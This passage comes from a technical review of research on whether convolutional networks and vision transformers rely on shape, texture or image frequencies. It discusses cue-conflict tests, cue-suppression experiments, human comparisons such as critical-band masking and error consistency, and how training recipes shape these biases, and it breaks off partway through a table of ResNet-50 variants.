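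A patch nine pixels wide is too small to hold a complete cycle of any wave below about 25 cycles per image, so the smallest BagNet has to work mainly with fine detail and local colour. Photographs evidently contain enough of both for a moderately accurate classifier. ResNet-50 could therefore use a texture strategy, but this doesn't prove that it does.

Training only on stylized images reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on photographs gave 76.7%, slightly above the ordinary network's accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues presented this gain as a benefit of learning shape. But *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* later tested the fine-tuned network on the same conflict images and found a shape bias of 22.9%, almost the same as the ordinary network's, so a higher shape bias can't explain the gain in accuracy.

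### First comparisons with transformers

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) used the same test to compare four vision transformers (ViTs) with a version of ResNet-50. All five had trained first on a larger version of ImageNet and then on the standard one. The ViTs had a higher shape bias. Further training on augmented images, including rotated, blurred and noisy ones, raised the shape bias of both the smallest ViT and the ResNet.

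Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, found a higher shape bias in DeiT-S than in a ResNet-50 with nearly the same number of parameters. They did not match the training recipes, and they note that transformers typically train with heavy augmentation. When they trained DeiT-S on stylized images without the usual augmentations, its shape bias reached 0.93, close to the human level, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was only 52.5%.

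They also built a DeiT-S with an extra "shape token", which learned to imitate a CNN trained on stylized images. Predictions from the ordinary class token had a shape bias of 0.39 and an ImageNet accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 0.47 and 67.7% for the shape token. Both sets of predictions came from the same network, so shape bias depends on how a network reaches its answer, and a single set of attention layers can support more than one value.

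*Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) added that larger ViTs, and ViTs with larger patches, favour shape more. Misleading texture affected DeiT-B less with 32-pixel patches than with 16-pixel patches. A plausible explanation is that larger patches lose more of the high frequencies. A 32-pixel patch contains 3,072 colour values, which the patch embedding must reduce to a token of 768 numbers, so it loses at least three quarters of the possible patterns. A 16-pixel patch has only 768 values, so its embedding need not lose any. If training keeps the strongest patterns, which in photographs are mostly coarse, the network with larger patches would lose fine detail first. However, the study compared accuracies and did not examine which patterns the embeddings kept.

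Later studies questioned both the test behind these early results and the conclusion they seemed to support, that convolution leads models to rely on texture and attention leads them to rely on shape.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, distinguish a network's preference for a cue from its reliance on it. When shape and texture conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous cue even if it could classify ordinary photographs without it. Burgert and colleagues also raise three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues ran the test.

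- Style transfer copies colour and pieces of shape along with texture. An image that combines a boat's shape with a chair texture, for example, still contains parts of chairs.
- It spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. A CNN that adds up local evidence from the whole image therefore receives far more evidence for the texture category.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

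Details of the original experiment support the first two objections. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture", so a network could give the texture answer by recognizing the shape of one small bottle. Their filled silhouettes had texture only inside the object, and the CNNs' texture bias was weaker on those images. The objection about icons is harder to assess because the people who tried to ignore shape still found it difficult, but they answered through the same kind of response screen.

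Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

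Twenty people took the same test, choosing from an alphabetical list of category names instead of icons. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
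| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

These results are evidence against the idea that CNNs rely mainly on texture. ResNet-50 with standard training kept about 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but only 28% when shuffling disrupted local shape. Disrupting local shape also reduced people's accuracy the most, though by far less than it reduced ResNet-50's.

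The results also count against the idea that transformers are inherently more shape-oriented. With no change in architecture, a modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's score for disrupted local shape from 28% to 62%, almost the same as ViT's 64%. ConvNeXt V2, a CNN with about a third as many parameters as ViT, differs from it by less than two points in every column. Both were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so their training data were roughly comparable.

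Architecture may still play a role. DeiT and Swin kept about 10 points more accuracy than the modern ResNet-50 when local shape was disrupted, but they are also more than three times as large. EfficientNet did worse than the standard ResNet-50 despite extensive training, which suggests that a longer training recipe doesn't always help.

The balance also depended on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on aerial and satellite images, and it lost much of its accuracy when they reduced texture. On medical images, it depended more on colour. On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture mattered more than it did with 16 broad categories, plausibly because surface detail helps tell similar animals apart. Still, 88% of the classes depended more on local shape than on texture. Zebras,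 spiders' webs and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

### Unequal suppression

The comparison of 80% with 28% would be conclusive only if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape, but by the study's own measures it removed less. Burgert and colleagues combined several image statistics into a texture score and a shape score, both equal to 1 for an unaltered image. With nearly the same settings as in the main experiment, bilateral filtering lowered the texture score to 0.52, removing about half of the texture. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid lowered the shape score to 0.18, removing more than four fifths of the shape. Burgert and colleagues also warn that some texture survives the filter.

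Shuffling also draws a grid of artificial edges across the image. As a control, just those edges were copied onto unshuffled photographs as lines two pixels wide. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on the photographs with lines and 0.07 on the shuffled ones, so the lines alone lowered its score considerably but could not explain the whole drop. With a 4-by-4 grid, the modern ResNet-50 scored 0.87 and 0.84, so the lines could account for most of the loss. ConvNeXt V2 scored 0.91 with the lines of an 8-by-8 grid, so networks also differ in how much the lines affect them.

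The networks were also trained differently. The standard ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs with only random crops and flips, while the modern one trained for 600 epochs with several strong augmentations. Some of these augmentations cover or replace parts of an image, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may prepare a network specifically for shuffled patches. They also counted a network's answer as correct only if its confidence was above 50%. When they accepted the most likely category instead, ConvNeXt V2's score for disrupted local shape rose from 65% to 75%, nearly the human level, and the standard ResNet-50's rose from 28% to 36%. The ranking of the three networks they rechecked stayed the same.

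The main result can reverse when shape and texture are suppressed to a similar degree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, and compared cases where the two destroyed similar amounts of the structure separating the categories. All five CNNs it tested, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, then lost more accuracy from blur than from grid distortion.

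That result doesn't restore the original claim, because blur is a poor way to isolate texture. Burgert and colleagues measured a shape score of 0.66 after Gaussian blur, compared with 0.80 after the bilateral filter. The five CNNs may therefore have lost some of their accuracy because blur weakened contours. Together, the two studies show that whether networks are found to rely on shape or texture depends on how researchers remove each cue and how they decide that two removals are equally strong.

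### Separate scores for shape and texture

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* keeps the aim of the original test but replaces its images and its score. It first shows how unclear the original images are. In a survey, people correctly named the shape category for 78% of them and the texture category for 42%. CNNs did worse when they could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, their top choice matched the shape category for 4% of the images and the texture category for 21%, and it matched neither for about three quarters.

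Restricting the answer to a few categories hides these failures. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but "rabbit" is not a permitted answer, the test records "cat" and credits the network with recognizing the cat's shape, even though its first choice was wrong.

The older images also mix shape and texture in uncontrolled proportions. In one, an elephant texture makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognizable. Across categories, networks' accuracy on the supposed shape cue correlated mainly with their accuracy on edge drawings and hardly at all with that on silhouettes. The images may therefore test recognition of contours more than recognition of overall form.

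Even with perfect images, a ratio would conceal how well a network uses either cue. Suppose one network identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, while another identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%:

$$\frac{8}{8+2}=\frac{80}{80+20}=0.8$$

The first network fails on 90 of every 100 images and the second on none. A network's shape bias can also rise even if the network gets no better at using shape. If the second network's texture score fell from 20% to 5% while its shape score stayed at 80%, its shape bias would rise from 80% to 94%.

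Something similar happens in real networks. A ResNet-50 trained to resist strong adversarial perturbations had a shape preference of about 90% on the older images when it could choose from all classes, but it recognized shapes less well than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the new images. The reputation of Ding and colleagues' large-kernel networks for using shape is also based on the older ratio, so their results have the same weakness.

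The new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images. It has ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. To make a shape image, software isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

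The benchmark scores each cue by the rank of the correct answer among all the network's classes:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $r_i$ is the correct answer's rank for image $i$. If the correct answers to three images rank first, second and fourth, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. A correct answer ranked just below first therefore adds more to the score than one ranked far down the list. The table gives the results for the networks most relevant to the common view.

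| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random crops only | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, eight modern recipes | 0.75–0.85 | 0.60–0.74 |
| ViT-S | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-S | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CMT-S | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 is almost equally sensitive to shape and texture on the newer images, but on the older ones it chose texture in 78% of the decisions that counted. Girija reports a texture bias of 55% for a baseline ResNet-50. These differences suggest that the choice of images strongly affects the result.

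Swin and CMT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, were more sensitive to shape than plain ViTs. The study attributes this to their designs, which combine local features into larger structures. The older images did not show this advantage, and on them Swin even appeared less sensitive to shape than ViT. The study did not test MaxViT, but like CMT, it combines convolution with attention at several scales, so it is plausibly also highly sensitive to shape.

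According to the study, its CNNs should not be compared with its transformers, because the CNNs in its architecture comparison were trained with only random crops, while the transformers were trained with stronger augmentations. The eight ResNet-50s trained with modern recipes allow a somewhat fairer comparison, and all of them were at least as sensitive to shape as the two plain ViTs. Their recipes still differed from the transformers' recipes, but the results don't support the idea that a network needs attention to use shape.

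REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shape images are white lines on black, unlike photographs, so a network can score poorly on shape because such drawings are unfamiliar. The same problem led Geirhos and colleagues to use style transfer. The shape and texture images show different categories, which makes the two sensitivities hard to compare directly. The study validates its benchmark partly by checking that training methods expected to promote the use of shape raise the measured shape preference, and it criticizes the method of Burgert and colleagues for failing this check. But the check assumes that those training methods do promote the use of shape.

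Tests with other kinds of images also fail to separate the two families clearly. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested how well networks recognize objects from fragments of their contours. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, CNNs averaged 32.5% and ViTs 31.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the features of most of the recent ViTs it tested still distinguish an object from its background when the textures are random. This is good evidence that these ViTs represent shape, but probing their features doesn't show how much they use shape to classify images. The study also doesn't show that CNNs lack this ability.

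### Frequency in the shape and texture tests

The filters that researchers use to suppress texture differ widely in how much high-frequency content they remove. Burgert and colleagues measured the share of an image's energy above a cutoff they set at 11 cycles per image. The bilateral filter reduced this share to 49% of its original value, Gaussian blur to 31% and box blur to 15%. A network that tolerates the bilateral filter may therefore still depend on the high frequencies that remain.

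The bilateral filter weakens fine detail more in some parts of an image than in others. Gaussian blur is a convolution, so it weakens every wave of a given frequency equally. With the settings Burgert and colleagues used, it halves the amplitude of waves at about 21 cycles per image and leaves about 1% at 56 cycles. The bilateral filter gives more weight to neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so it averages the hairs of a cat's coat together but mixes in little of a differently coloured wall behind the cat. The fine detail in the coat weakens, while the fine detail in the outline mostly survives.

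ResNet-50's 80% in the texture column isn't evidence against a reliance on high frequencies, because the network could be using the sharp outlines that the filter preserved.

Blurring an image leaves coarse textures largely intact. For example, zebra stripes that repeat ten times across an image can keep about 85% of their amplitude under a Gaussian blur. If researchers assume that blurring removes texture, they will mistake a network's use of those stripes for use of shape.

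Shuffling patches disrupts how an image is arranged over distance, so it doesn't directly test which frequencies a network uses. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with pieces 75 pixels wide but only 28% with pieces 37 pixels wide. If the artificial edges don't explain the difference, the network needs features that fit in the larger pieces but not the smaller ones, such as a wheel or an animal's head. A contour 60 pixels long may be only two pixels wide, so the "local shape" ResNet-50 relies on could be finely detailed, large, or both.

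The shape images in REFINED-BIAS are line drawings. A thin line contains high and low frequencies in nearly equal strength, so networks could recognize the drawings from either. The high shape sensitivity of Swin and CMT therefore doesn't imply that they rely on low frequencies. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to filter the drawings, measure the sensitivities again, and account for any change in shape bias caused by the blurring itself.

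Geirhos and colleagues' own experiments provide the clearest evidence against equating shape with low frequencies. Training on stylized images made their ResNet-50 far more likely to choose shape over texture, with a shape bias of 81%, but also more dependent on fine detail. It handled almost every distortion better than the ordinary network but was more vulnerable to low-pass filtering. On a standard set of corrupted images, its relative error for random noise fell from 79.8 to 71.2, while its relative error for out-of-focus blur rose from 74.7 to 88.8. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain unusually strong high frequencies and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

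## Comparisons with human observers

A human-like shape bias is poor evidence that a network uses the same image frequencies as people, as the ResNet-50 trained on stylized images illustrates. Determining whether it does requires giving people and networks the same frequency test.

### Critical-band masking

Critical-band masking adds noise to one frequency band at a time and measures how much an observer can tolerate before recognition fails. The less noise the observer can tolerate in a band, the more recognition depends on that band. Fletcher invented the method to study hearing, and Solomon and Pelli later used it to find which frequencies people use to recognize letters. They use a band about one octave wide, whatever the alphabet, font or size.

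In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) gave the test to 14 people and 76 networks. They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to greyscale and reduced the contrast to 20%, so that strong noise wouldn't push pixels past black or white. They then added noise of four strengths in seven octave-wide bands, with centres doubling from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Observers chose among 16 broad categories, and people had no time limit.

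For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that lowered accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to the seven results and took its width at half height as the observer's bandwidth.

Each octave of a typical photograph holds about the same energy, so noise tests that use octave-wide bands avoid the bias of tests that use bands of equal width in cycles.

People recognized objects using a band of frequencies one octave wide, the same width as for letters. Subramanian and colleagues had expected a wider band, because objects contain features of many sizes. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide. Human sensitivity typically peaks at 28 to 56 cycles per image, so people did not rely on the coarsest structure in this test. A one-octave band centred at 40 cycles per image runs from about 28 to 57 cycles, while a three-octave band with the same centre runs from 14 cycles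 to the 112-cycle limit of the pixel grid. The networks were therefore sensitive to noise both above and below the frequencies that mattered to people.

The 76 networks included CNNs trained on ImageNet, vision transformers, networks trained without labels and networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Subramanian and colleagues found frequency bands more than twice as wide as the human one across architectures and training methods, and they treated network type as irrelevant to most of their analyses. CNNs and transformers thus differ from people in the same way. This counts against the idea that attention gives a network human frequency preferences, though there could still be a smaller difference between the two families.

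The measured width partly reflects how sensitive an observer is to noise in general. A band scores 0 if even the strongest noise leaves accuracy above 50%, 1 if the strongest noise is just enough to lower it to 50%, and one more point for each halving of the noise needed. Suppose an observer scores 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 in five neighbouring bands. The curve falls to half its height one octave either side of the peak, so it is two octaves wide. A second observer who needs only half as much noise in every band would score 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, giving a curve three octaves wide. The second observer looks less selective, although the ratios between its thresholds are the same. Some of the networks' extra width could come from greater general sensitivity to noise. Still, noise in the outer bands reduces the networks' accuracy and leaves people's almost unchanged.

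The one-octave width for humans is also a rough estimate. The seven measured points are an octave apart, so the width depends mainly on one or two of them. Its agreement with earlier results for letters makes it more credible.

The bandwidth, centre and peak sensitivity of the networks' bands together accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias between networks, but more shape-biased networks had less human-like bands. Adversarial training, which engineers often use to increase robustness and shape bias, made the bands even wider. Adversarially trained networks are therefore less like people than ordinary networks are in the frequencies they use, even if they choose shape more often.

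### Error consistency and blurred test images

Researchers also compare people with networks by checking whether they make mistakes on the same images. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), Wolff, Klein and colleagues tested whether a network's mistakes become more like people's when a filter removes fine detail from the images.

The model-vs-human benchmark contains 17 sets of images in 16 broad categories. Twelve sets have distortions such as added noise or inverted colours, and the other five are sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylized pictures and the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. The human observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern intended to cut short further processing in the brain.

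The benchmark measures agreement by error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to two lists of right and wrong answers:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. A value of 1 means they fail on the same images, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

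Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68. If they actually both get the same 12 images wrong, they agree on 84 images (72 right and 12 wrong), and $\kappa$ is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32, or 0.5.

Before this work, Imagen, a text-to-image model that other researchers had turned into a classifier, had the highest error consistency, at 0.31. Its shape bias was 0.99. Those researchers suggested that either learning to generate images or the noise added during training might make a model's responses more like a person's. If learning to generate images were the cause, that would hint that human vision also relies on an internal model of how images arise.

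Wolff and colleagues suggested that the explanation may be simpler, because Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it. A row of 64 pixels can carry at most 32 cycles, so a photograph 224 pixels wide loses everything between 32 and 112 cycles per image, no matter how the model was trained.

A test of this explanation used OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer that doesn't generate images and learned to match pictures with captions from the LAION-2B collection. Only its test images were filtered. On unfiltered images, its error consistency with humans was 0.28. Shrinking the images to 64 pixels and enlarging them again raised this to 0.35, above Imagen's score, and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels raised it to 0.37. Two observers who each classify 80 of 100 images correctly would share 8 or 9 of their 20 errors at a consistency of 0.28,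 about 10 at 0.37, and 4 by chance.

That is a modest number of extra shared errors, but people don't agree perfectly with one another either. Wolff and colleagues report that the blur halved the gap that Imagen had left between network-human and human-human agreement, which implies an error consistency of about 0.43 between two people. Blur also raised error consistency for most of the other networks they tested, and raised it more than training on blurred images did.

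The blur also raised OpenCLIP's shape bias, from 0.60 on unfiltered images, and stronger blur always raised it further. Imagen's training objective is therefore not needed to explain its shape bias. Shape bias also rises if blur makes the conflicting texture harder for the network to identify, so the increase doesn't show that blur improves shape recognition.

A related complication is that the maximum error consistency depends on how closely the two observers' accuracies match. If a person is right on 80% of images and a network on 95%, they can share at most 5 errors per 100 images, and $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.35. A network that made no mistakes would score 0. Blur could therefore raise the score partly by lowering the network's accuracy on images where it had been better than people. Wolff and colleagues discuss this trade-off between accuracy and error consistency and calculate the best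 combinations of the two that any classifier could reach on the benchmark. Blur beyond a certain strength lowered error consistency again.

Because of the same trade-off, human-like use of frequencies does not necessarily mean better recognition. A network scores higher on error consistency when it fails on the same images as people. Such a network could help predict which road signs drivers will misread, but one that uses the extra detail might read the signs more accurately. Recent networks already outperform people on some of the benchmark's distortions.

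Wolff and colleagues also used optimization to choose the filter, adjusting the strength of each frequency so that the frozen OpenCLIP network would be right where people were typically right and wrong where they were typically wrong. They concluded from the result that low-pass filters are probably the best choice for this purpose. The evidence is limited because the filter had 12,544 adjustable values and the benchmark had fewer than 12,000 images, all of which were used to fit the filter. To prevent overfitting, they smoothed the filter and added a penalty that pulled its values toward zero. The penalty removes any frequency that doesn't help the fit, so a weak high-frequency band in the final filter could mean either that those frequencies make the network less human-like or that they make no difference.

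### Human contrast sensitivity

Blur might make networks more human-like because people see a blurred image too. The eye's optics weaken fine detail before light reaches the retina, and the visual cortex filters the signal further. Vision scientists describe the combined effect with the contrast sensitivity function. They show an observer striped patterns and find the lowest visible contrast at each frequency. Sensitivity is one divided by that contrast, so a threshold of 1% contrast gives a sensitivity of 100.

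With long viewing times, people are most sensitive to middle frequencies. As viewing time shortens, the peak moves toward lower frequencies, until their sensitivity curve resembles a low-pass filter. Wolff and colleagues compared published measurements of human sensitivity with Gaussian filters of different widths. For a presentation of 200 milliseconds, the Gaussian that produced the highest error consistency was close to the one that best fitted human sensitivity.

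This match supports their explanation, but mostly at low frequencies. The comparison weighted each frequency by its usual energy in photographs, which falls as one over frequency squared. For the benchmark's images, which were 3 degrees wide in the observer's field of view, about 94% of the total weight lies below 15 cycles per image, where the best blur keeps more than half of each wave's amplitude. The fit is therefore a weak test of the fine detail that the blur removes. Contrast sensitivity also describes which stripes people can detect, and people needn't use every detail they can see to recognize an object.

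The blur results seem to conflict with the masking results. A blur of 2.5 pixels halves the amplitude of waves at about 17 cycles per image, leaves 15% of it at 28 cycles and removes nearly all of it at 56. Yet people are typically most sensitive to noise between 28 and 56 cycles in the masking test.

Viewing conditions could account for much of the difference. How easily people see a pattern depends on how many cycles fall within one degree of the visual field. In an image 3 degrees wide, 28 to 56 cycles per image is about 9 to 19 cycles per degree. If the same image is 10 degrees wide, the range is only 2.8 to 5.6 cycles per degree, which is much easier to see. Subramanian and colleagues recruited their participants online, where viewing distance and screen size vary, and gave them unlimited time. People in the model-vs-human tests saw small images briefly. A network's frequency scale is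 fixed because it receives the same pixels whatever the viewing size. For people, a band in cycles per image holds only for a particular viewing size and duration.

The frequencies people use might also depend on the categories they are choosing between. For example, they might use higher frequencies to tell two breeds of cat apart than to tell a cat from a car. Similarly, the ResNet-50 of Burgert and colleagues depended more on texture with 1,000 classes than with 16. Neither the masking test nor the blur test measured whether the choice of categories has this effect on people.

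### Fine detail in a large transformer

Blurring the images changed which ones OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 got wrong and how often it chose shape over texture. The result is evidence against the common view, because removing fine detail would have barely changed the model's answers if it relied only on coarse structure. This large transformer therefore uses high frequencies that people don't use in a 200-millisecond glimpse.

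The network's self-attention evidently didn't prevent that. Its 16-by-16 token grid can represent at most 8 cycles per image. The blur keeps about 85% of the amplitude at 8 cycles and progressively less at higher frequencies, so it mostly removed detail within individual patches.

As with any filtered photograph, some answers may have changed because the images looked unfamiliar. But unfamiliarity alone wouldn't be expected to make the network's errors more like those of people who saw the sharp versions. The experiment can't show whether a CNN trained on the same captions would use more or less fine detail. Its results contradict the claim that transformers ignore high frequencies, but transformers may still use them less than CNNs do.

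### Silhouettes and outlines

If networks with global attention recognize objects by their overall form, as people can, they should do well when only that form is visible. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested this in an *iScience* study, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report. They compared people with more than 200 networks that varied widely in design and training, using 240 images from 48 everyday categories.

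Some images were solid black silhouettes. Others showed a surface such as fur with no outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved its inner detail but destroyed its usual overall outline. None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. When recognition depended on the silhouette alone, even the best network consistently did worse than people.

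Südostschweiz attributes the gap to the networks' reliance on local detail and texture. Convolution alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the networks were so varied. Another possible explanation is that the training photographs rarely contain solid black shapes, which people know from signs and shadows.

The images also don't correspond exactly to frequency bands. A silhouette has no fine texture, but its sharp border still contains high frequencies. Filling the frame with small copies of an object moves every feature to higher frequencies, so a network could fail on such an image because the features are too fine for it, even if it doesn't rely on the overall outline.

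*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) also compared people with networks, using computer models of objects covered in the textures of other objects. When the outer contour was the only cue to shape, five top-performing networks identified the shape on 35% of trials and the texture on 27%, while people identified the shape on 87% and the texture on 56%.

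The experimenters told people which cue to name, but measured the probability that each network gave to both cues. People's results for shape and texture therefore come from separate instructions, and their sum can exceed 100%. Instructions also differ between studies. Burgert and colleagues, for instance, asked people to go by their first impression and let them answer "not clear". Still, people named the shape more often than the networks identified either cue, which is hard to attribute to the instructions. By the usual ratio, the five networks had a shape bias of about 56%, even though they missed the shape on almost two thirds of the trials.

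People also do better than models when an object's outline is incomplete. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* tested 50 people and more than 1,000 models on objects shown only as scattered fragments of their edges. The people remained highly accurate, while most of the models performed near chance. The ImageNet-trained CNNs and ViTs did about equally well, so attention didn't give ViTs an advantage in joining fragments into a form.

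Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024), in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, described the difference between people and networks in terms of the frequencies of an object's outline rather than those of the image. Recording the position at each step around the outline gives a repeating signal, which has a Fourier transform. Low shape frequencies describe the overall form, such as the long oval of a fish, and high ones describe small bumps, such as the spines on its fin. People are much more sensitive to the low shape frequencies than ImageNet-trained networks are.

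Low shape frequencies differ from low image frequencies. A smooth oval drawn with a line two pixels wide has almost only low shape frequencies, but much of the drawing's energy is at high image frequencies. An observer who recognizes the oval may therefore be using both global shape and fine detail.

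## Experiments that vary training and data

Because CNNs and transformers usually differ in training as well as architecture, several researchers have kept the architecture fixed and varied the training.

### Augmentation and training objective

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether shape is hard for CNNs to learn. They used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter, and trained networks to identify either the large letter (the "shape") or the small one (the "texture"). AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones. This suggests that the texture bias Geirhos and colleagues measured comes mainly from training on ImageNet rather than from convolution.

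Random cropping during training is part of why ResNet-50 has a low shape bias. The standard recipe cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the photograph and resizes it to the input size. A small crop of a cat may contain only fur and part of a leg, which makes the overall outline an unreliable cue. When Hermann and colleagues always cropped the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

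Random cropping also lowers the frequency of textures, measured in cycles per image. Hairs that repeat 70 times across a photograph repeat about 20 times across a square crop with 8% of its area. A network trained on such crops may therefore learn to rely on texture without relying on the highest frequencies.

Hermann and colleagues then added more changes to ResNet-50's training, one after another. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it, and the figures are percentages.

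| Training | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| Changes applied to more images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
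| Three times as many epochs | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

The share of answers that matched the shape more than tripled, so the higher shape bias doesn't come only from a loss of texture recognition. An augmentation can also raise shape bias without weakening fine detail. Colour distortion alone raised it to 25.8%, slightly more than blur did (25.2%), even though it leaves the edges and hairs in the picture.

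The training objective had smaller effects. A ResNet-50 trained to detect how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained with class labels. SimCLR, a contrastive method, gave 37.0%, but training with labels and SimCLR's augmentations gave 40.4%. SimCLR's increase over ordinary training with labels therefore probably comes from its augmentations.

Hermann and colleagues also replaced every convolution in ResNet-50 with attention over a 7-by-7 neighbourhood and kept the training settings the same. The shape bias was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% with convolution. Image-dependent attention weights are evidently not enough to make a network favour shape. They didn't test global attention, which might have a different effect.

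Even the texture-biased networks retained a lot of shape information. Using ResNet-50's last convolutional features, a linear classifier identified the shape in 66.2% of the conflict images, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. Training may therefore change how much a network relies on shape more than whether it represents shape.

Later comparisons included CLIP networks, which learn from captions. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that ViTs had a stronger shape bias than ConvNeXts when both were trained with labels, but that the gap was much smaller when both were trained with CLIP. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) reported that CLIP networks with a CNN encoder also have a strong shape bias.

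Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet with class labels weakens that bias. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that the bias persists if fine-tuning keeps CLIP's contrastive objective. Both studies of CLIP's robustness found that fine-tuning at a higher resolution makes the networks more texture-biased. Higher-resolution images can hold finer detail, but none of these three studies filtered the images to check which frequencies the networks used.

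### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, directly measured frequency reliance in 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but differed in augmentation, objective and training recipe. Some were trained on adversarial images, but none on photographs from outside ImageNet.

Gavrikov and Keuper measured low-frequency bias by applying low-pass filters to photographs, with cut-offs of 11, 22, 33 and 44 cycles per image in each direction. They averaged a network's accuracy over the four filters and divided that average by the network's accuracy on unfiltered photographs. High-frequency bias is the same ratio for high-pass filters with the same cut-offs. The table shows seven of the networks.

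| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Shape bias | Low-frequency bias | High-frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.2 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Modern recipe (torchvision) | 80.3 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
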